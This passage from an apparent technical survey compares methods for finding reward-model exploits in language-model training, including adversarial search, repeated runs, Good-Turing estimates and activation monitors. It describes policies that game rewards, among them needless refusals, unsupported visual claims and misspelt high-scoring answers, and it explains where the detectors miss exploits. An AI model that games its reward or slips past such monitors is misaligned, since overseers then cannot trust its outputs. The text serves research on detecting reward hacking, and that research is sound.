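The first term steers the text towards a high score, and the second keeps it fluent. The reward model was trained on complete responses, but the search uses it to score unfinished text. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this approximation because scoring every possible continuation would take too long. A similar search, starting from a policy trained on the normal preferences, looks for good responses with low scores. Considering ten or more tokens at each position uncovered more overrated responses but made the text less readable.

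In one example, the data contained two answers to a question about misusing personal data, which scored 3.4 and 2.8. The search found a misspelt answer that scored 6.0.

REFORM searches for variants of only 5 per cent of the training pairs, those that the original model ranks most confidently, and keeps the variants that reverse the order of a pair. The two datasets in the experiments, both about helpful and harmless answers, grew by a tenth. The cost in ordinary accuracy was small:

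| Reward model | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Retrained from scratch with the failures added | 62.69% | 67.01% |
| Original, trained further on the failures alone | – | 51.51% |

After full retraining, the larger of the two drops was nine of the 512 test pairs in a dataset, which could be chance. Training further on the failures alone brought the model's accuracy close to that of guessing. Corrections can therefore make scores worse elsewhere unless the original comparisons remain in the training data.

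Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by making them wordier, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's, though capitalisation was an exception. But the measure counts how often a good response no longer outscores the worse one after the alteration, so it detects scores that are too low but not scores that are too high.

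The policies optimized against the new scores give indirect evidence about peaks. Answers produced with best-of-16 and two training methods were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful, as rated by Google's Gemini model, so these policies did not run into a serious new peak. However, one of the training runs used early stopping, and best-of-16 stays close to the base policy, so neither would have revealed a peak further away. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their search cannot generate every failure, and they do not claim that the result is robust in general.

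### Training the scorer against an adapting generator

REFORM searches a fixed reward model and then retrains it. Juneja and colleagues instead alternate between search and retraining, updating a generator of faulty reasoning steps five times and then the process reward model five times. The generator rewrites a step from a correct solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

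The generator's mistakes became subtler during training. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one. Half of the steps used to train the scorer were correct, and half came from current and earlier versions of the generator. Including the earlier versions ensures that the scorer still detects old errors as it learns to detect new ones.

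Juneja and colleagues report that their scorer improved the accuracy of models it guided by 3.4 percentage points over the best comparable scorer, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance examination problems. Plain averages of the accuracies they list give smaller gains of 2.3 and 3.1 points. The new scorer did slightly worse on MATH500, the benchmark most like the training data.

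Its use as a reward is a more direct test for unintended peaks. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with three kinds of reward:

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Best comparable process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained process reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

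Accuracy rose well above its starting level, so this policy did not collapse into empty or meaningless answers as others had under process rewards. The comparable scorer did not cause a collapse either, so the adversarial training may not be what prevented one. A longer run could still end in collapse, as it did for Cheng and colleagues.

The scorer still accepted some wrong steps. It often failed to catch solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as applying the alternating series test to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced this kind of error, so the scorer had little chance to learn to detect it. A larger generator improved results more than a larger scorer did, which fits that explanation.

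The theory does not guarantee that such gaps will close. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, at which neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, but they do not claim that training reaches it. Even at the equilibrium, the scorer may accept some errors that the generator does not produce because the KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

The correctness labels can also introduce new mistakes. During training, an automatic check compares each rewritten step with a reference solution by its wording, numbers and order of operations. A valid step that uses a different method may fail the check, and the scorer learns to reject it. If that happens often enough, the highest scores will go to solutions that resemble the reference, whether or not their reasoning is better.

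## How to test for peaks that have not been found

The adversarially trained process reward model still accepted errors that its generator seldom wrote. Every search has such gaps, so when a search finds nothing new, there may be no more peaks, or the search may have been unable to reach them.

### What a test must establish

To show that a scorer has an unintended peak alongside an intended one, developers need evidence that the two high-scoring regions are separate, that a policy can reach both, and that behaviour in at least one fails the intended objective.

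Whether two high-scoring points are separate peaks depends on the scores along the routes between them as well as the scores around each point. In the worked example of correctness and length, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the score drops from 2 to 1. A route along the edges through (1, 1) never drops below 1.75. No route does better, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are separate peaks, but the dip between them is only a quarter of a point. Nobody can check every route between two texts, so developers can only report the smallest dip they found.

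Whether a policy can reach a region depends on how it is trained, so the best evidence is a training run that ends there, with the starting policy, algorithm and budget that the developers intend to use. A policy that starts from ordinary language would not end at high-scoring gibberish in such a run.

Evaluating the behaviour requires a judge that makes different mistakes from the scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as well as T5-XXL for this reason.

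### Why a two-humped histogram is not enough

A histogram of scores can have two humps even when the reward function has only one peak. The histogram shows how many responses received each score, which depends on what the policy writes as well as on the reward function. Suppose the score rises steadily with length, so that the only peak is at the longest answer. If the policy writes either very short or very long answers, the histogram will still have two humps.

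The scoring function alone can also create humps in the distribution of scores. Many scorers end in a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If responses are spread evenly over internal values from −6 to 6, about 32 per cent score below 0.1, another 32 per cent score above 0.9, and only 3 per cent score between 0.4 and 0.5. The humps appear even though the score never dips as the internal value rises.

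Tiwari and colleagues added unfounded assumptions to solutions and found that the changes in the Qwen scorer's reward clustered at −1 and near zero. The scorer evidently penalised some of the corrupted solutions heavily and missed others. The histogram doesn't show whether a policy could move between the two clusters without losing reward.

Several peaks can also be mistaken for one. All three peaks in the worked example score 2, so the scores of samples taken near them would form a single hump. Separating the peaks requires grouping responses by their content or behaviour.

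### Repeated runs from different starts

Developers can train many policies on the same frozen scorer and group the results by behaviour. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) did this at Electronic Arts with a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. To find tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper too reliably, they trained agents to score against it. The reward came from the game's rules and calculations, not from a learned model, but the search for peaks is the same.

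Of 20 runs with different random seeds, 9 ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand shot from the right. Fuchs and colleagues described each agent by its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Such averages can mislead, as in a later experiment where one agent shot from two positions, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from its average position. Fuchs and colleagues suggest clustering the individual shots instead. For language models, this would mean clustering individual responses before grouping policies.

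New random seeds may not be enough, because language model training runs usually all start from the same reference policy. In the worked example, 20 starting points chosen uniformly at random from the square would miss the worthless corner less than once in 2,000 attempts. But if all 20 lay very close to the line c = l, every run would end at (1, 1). Varying the starting policy therefore also helps, for example by using different pretrained models or a policy trained on reversed preferences.

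*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the policy could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after developers close the loophole.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The Good-Turing estimate (Good, 1953) gives the chance that the next run will find a new peak. It is the number of peaks found exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 20 independent runs end 12 times at one peak, 5 times at another and once each at three more, the estimate is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

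To see why, imagine shuffling the order of the 20 runs. If one of the three runs with a unique result comes last, it discovers a new peak. If any other run comes last, it does not. The last run therefore has a 3 in 20 chance of a discovery, and the chance for the next run should be about the same. More formally, if a run ends at peak i with probability pᵢ, the chance that it finds a new peak after n earlier runs is

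Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and the expected number of peaks seen exactly once in n + 1 runs is n + 1 times this sum.

With 20 runs the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points, by a standard approximation. The estimate also does not give the number of undiscovered peaks, since the 15 per cent could belong to one peak or be spread across a hundred.

The runs must be independent and use the same scorer, algorithm, budget and distribution of starting points. Each must continue until it settles. The grouping must also be right, because splitting one behaviour in two can create false singletons, and grouping an exploit with good answers hides a peak.

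The estimate is zero for the hockey agents because both strategies occurred more than once. Other strategies could still exist, since a strategy that 5 per cent of runs reach has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

After each run, Fuchs and colleagues withheld all reward for shots of the same type within 2 metres of the strategy just found, then trained a new agent. In each of two such experiments, agents found the original pair of strategies and eight more within ten rounds. When the team first showed results from this method to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. One experiment ran for 30 rounds over 48 hours. In 11 of the last 20 rounds, the agent scored on less than 10 per cent of its attempts, the cut-off for a useful strategy.

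These discoveries do not contradict the estimate of zero, which applies only to further runs with the original reward. Masking can also produce false discoveries, because an agent may settle just outside the 2-metre circle, on the slope of an old peak. One could check this by removing the mask and training the agent further. If it returns to the old strategy, it had not found a separate peak.

The two masked experiments found mostly similar strategies, but each found some that the other missed. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of an exploit after a repair does not prove that the repair worked. They still needed people to test repairs and to distinguish exploits from legitimate ways of scoring.

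The Good-Turing estimate does not hold for a stronger optimiser, because a stronger optimiser changes the probabilities pᵢ. Suppose a policy writes a certain exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit takes over any run in which it appears. A run of 10,000 responses has a 1 per cent chance of ending with it, so 20 such runs have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. A run of 10 million responses would almost certainly find it.

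Longer training can also move a policy past the behaviour where shorter runs stopped. With the lowest-step rule, Cheng and colleagues' policy did not collapse until step 270. Twenty runs of 200 steps might all have ended in the same good behaviour, which would have given an estimate of zero. The estimate is useful only if the test runs are as long and as strong as the run whose outcome the developers want to predict.

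### Clusters and outliers in internal representations

Looking for unusual responses during a single run takes less compute. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built a reward model with an information bottleneck for this purpose. The bottleneck condenses each response into a short vector (128 numbers in the best setting), and the score depends only on that vector. Training penalises any information in the vector that does not help to predict people's preferences.

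The Cluster Separation Index measures how far a policy's responses have moved in this space. An algorithm called DBSCAN first sorts the trained policy's responses into dense groups, without a preset number of groups. One then calculates the centre of each group and its distance dᵢ to the nearest response that the policy wrote before reward training. The index weights each distance by the number of responses in the group, |Cᵢ|:

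CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

For example, 80 responses at a distance of 0.5 and 20 at a distance of 6 give an index of 160. If all 100 had stayed at 0.5, the index would be 50.

The index can be used even if the policy was not trained on the bottleneck model. In one run on a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when a group of outliers appeared. GPT-4 labelled responses as over-optimised if they were too cautious, missed the user's intent or were repetitive, and most of the responses it labelled this way lay far from the earlier responses. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern on 16 datasets. They propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its previous changes.

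The list of groups gives more information about peaks than the index does, because two exploits with 10 responses each at a distance of 6 add as much to the index as one exploit with 20 responses at the same distance. Each group is still only a candidate peak, since two groups may belong to the same high-scoring region. DBSCAN also leaves isolated responses unassigned, and the published pseudocode appears to treat them all as one group, whose centre may not be close to any of them.

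*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2025 successor, tests single responses instead. If the vectors of the earlier responses follow a bell curve in many dimensions, one can calculate how often an ordinary response would lie as far out as a given new one. The test flags a response if this probability is below 0.01. The share of flagged responses indicates how severe the hacking is. About 1 per cent of ordinary responses are flagged by chance, so 10 flags among 1,000 responses do not suggest hacking. The share does not show whether the flagged responses use one exploit or several.

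Both methods need a reward model with a bottleneck. Miao and colleagues found that some outliers in a standard reward model's representations were not over-optimised. Even with a bottleneck, some outliers may be good answers of an unfamiliar kind, and some exploits may not be outliers. If the model gives a fabricated proof and a valid one the same vector, no distance measure can distinguish them, although a second model trained on different data might. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's labels, which cover a few familiar kinds of exploit.

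*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) detects reward hacking from the policy's internal activity instead of the reward model's. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to break the activity of both copies into recurring features, then trained a classifier on those features to recognise hacking while the model writes. Because the classifier learns from known examples, it may miss a new kind of exploit.

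### Plots of reward over slices of policy space

An older way to look for peaks is to change the weights of a trained policy along two directions and plot the average reward at each point as a height. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry et al., 2022) presents such surfaces for 27 widely used reinforcement learning environments. It also plots the reward along the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, and reports many cliffs, where the expected reward suddenly drops. The algorithm A2C often went over these cliffs, while the newer PPO avoided them. Cliffs can therefore affect whether a policy stays at a peak it has reached.

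A two-dimensional slice shows only two of the million independent directions in which a policy with a million weights can change. If another peak lies in a random direction, moving within the slice covers only about 0.14 per cent of the distance to it.

A slice can also show separate peaks where there is only one. If the highest rewards lie on an upright ring, a horizontal slice through its centre cuts the ring at two points, and the plot shows two peaks with a valley between them. In the full space, the ring connects these points with no loss of reward. Two peaks in a plot may also represent identical policies, because reordering a neural network's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour.

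A plot of the reward over a plane can refute a claimed peak by showing that the reward rises next to it, but it cannot confirm the peak, because the reward may rise in a direction outside the plane. Basin volume has the same limitation. To look for unintended peaks, one could plot an independent measure of quality over the same plane and find places where the learned reward is high but the quality is low.

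### Several exploits in one scorer

*EvalSafetyGap* advises against combining kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds in models that process images and text. In the main task, a model sees a picture and has to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. It can exploit the reward by refusing harmless questions, by citing visual details that the picture doesn't support, or by repeating a template. A single response can do several of these at once.

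The first reward in the experiment scored only the structure of the output and favoured refusals. The second added keyword matching against a reference answer, and the third added a keyword-based check of visual evidence. The table shows the share of responses that a separate judge classed as exploits, for the smallest model:

| Reward | Clear-cut questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
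| With answer matching | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With answer matching and evidence check | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Answer matching reduced the reward for needless refusals. The evidence check then also rewarded responses for naming visual details, whether or not the details were right.

Yao and colleagues also calculate the exploit rate among responses that score higher than the model's response to the same prompt before reward training. Suppose the score rises on 60 of 100 prompts, and 36 of those 60 new responses are exploits, along with 4 of the other 40. The exploit rate is 40 per cent overall but 60 per cent among the higher-scoring responses. In several experiments, the rate among higher-scoring responses exceeded the overall rate, so the gains in reward were concentrated on exploits. They conclude that training creates new failures, but their formula does not check whether the earlier response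 was already an exploit. The judge also belonged to the same Qwen3-VL family as the trained models, so it may share some of their blind spots.

Developers can test a detection method on exploits they have planted themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits of four types in 21 text games and measures how often language models use them. The rates varied widely even within one type, partly because some planted bugs were easier to discover than others. A developer could similarly plant ten exploits in a scorer and count how many a search finds. If the search finds eight, it probably misses about a fifth of exploits of similar difficulty, but unplanned exploits may be harder to find.

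### Methods compared

The last column of the table shows whether a method needs an independent judgement of quality to identify a peak as unintended.

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | What it misses | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new agent on the frozen scorer | Scores | Peaks that the first policy never visited | Peaks that the new agent cannot reach | Yes |
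| Repeated runs, grouped by behaviour | Scores | Peaks that training often reaches | Rare peaks and those that need a stronger optimiser | Yes |
| Masking strategies already found | Scores and control of the reward | Peaks that more dominant ones conceal | Differences that the similarity rule ignores | Yes |
| Tracking a gold score as optimisation increases | Scores and a gold reward model | The point at which real gains stop | Whether the policy drifted or switched peaks | Yes, from the gold model |
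| Ensemble disagreement | Several scorers | Errors peculiar to some scorers | Errors common to all | Yes, to decide which scorer is right |
| Controlled edits and rephrasing | Scores | Errors that the scorer overlooks and reliance on wording | Behaviour unlike the original texts | Only to check what each edit changed |
| Scoring every one-token answer | Scores | The exact maximum among those answers | Everything about longer answers | Yes |
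| Gradient search | The scorer's weights | High-scoring additions to a text | Responses of any other form | No, if the text is already known to be wrong |
| Training or steering a generator of bad responses | Scores | Overrated responses of the kind it writes | Errors that it seldom makes | Only to confirm that the responses are bad |
| Clusters and outliers in representations | A reward model with a bottleneck | Groups of unusual responses | Exploits that resemble ordinary answers | Yes |
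| Classifier on the policy's activity | The policy's internal activity and examples of hacking | Exploits similar to the examples | New kinds of exploit | Yes, to label the examples |
| Plots over slices | The policy's weights and scores | Cliffs and better points near a claimed peak | Almost all directions | Yes |
| Strategy-collapse signal of Huang and colleagues | The policy's output probabilities | Early signs of concentration on one strategy | Whether that strategy is an exploit | Yes |
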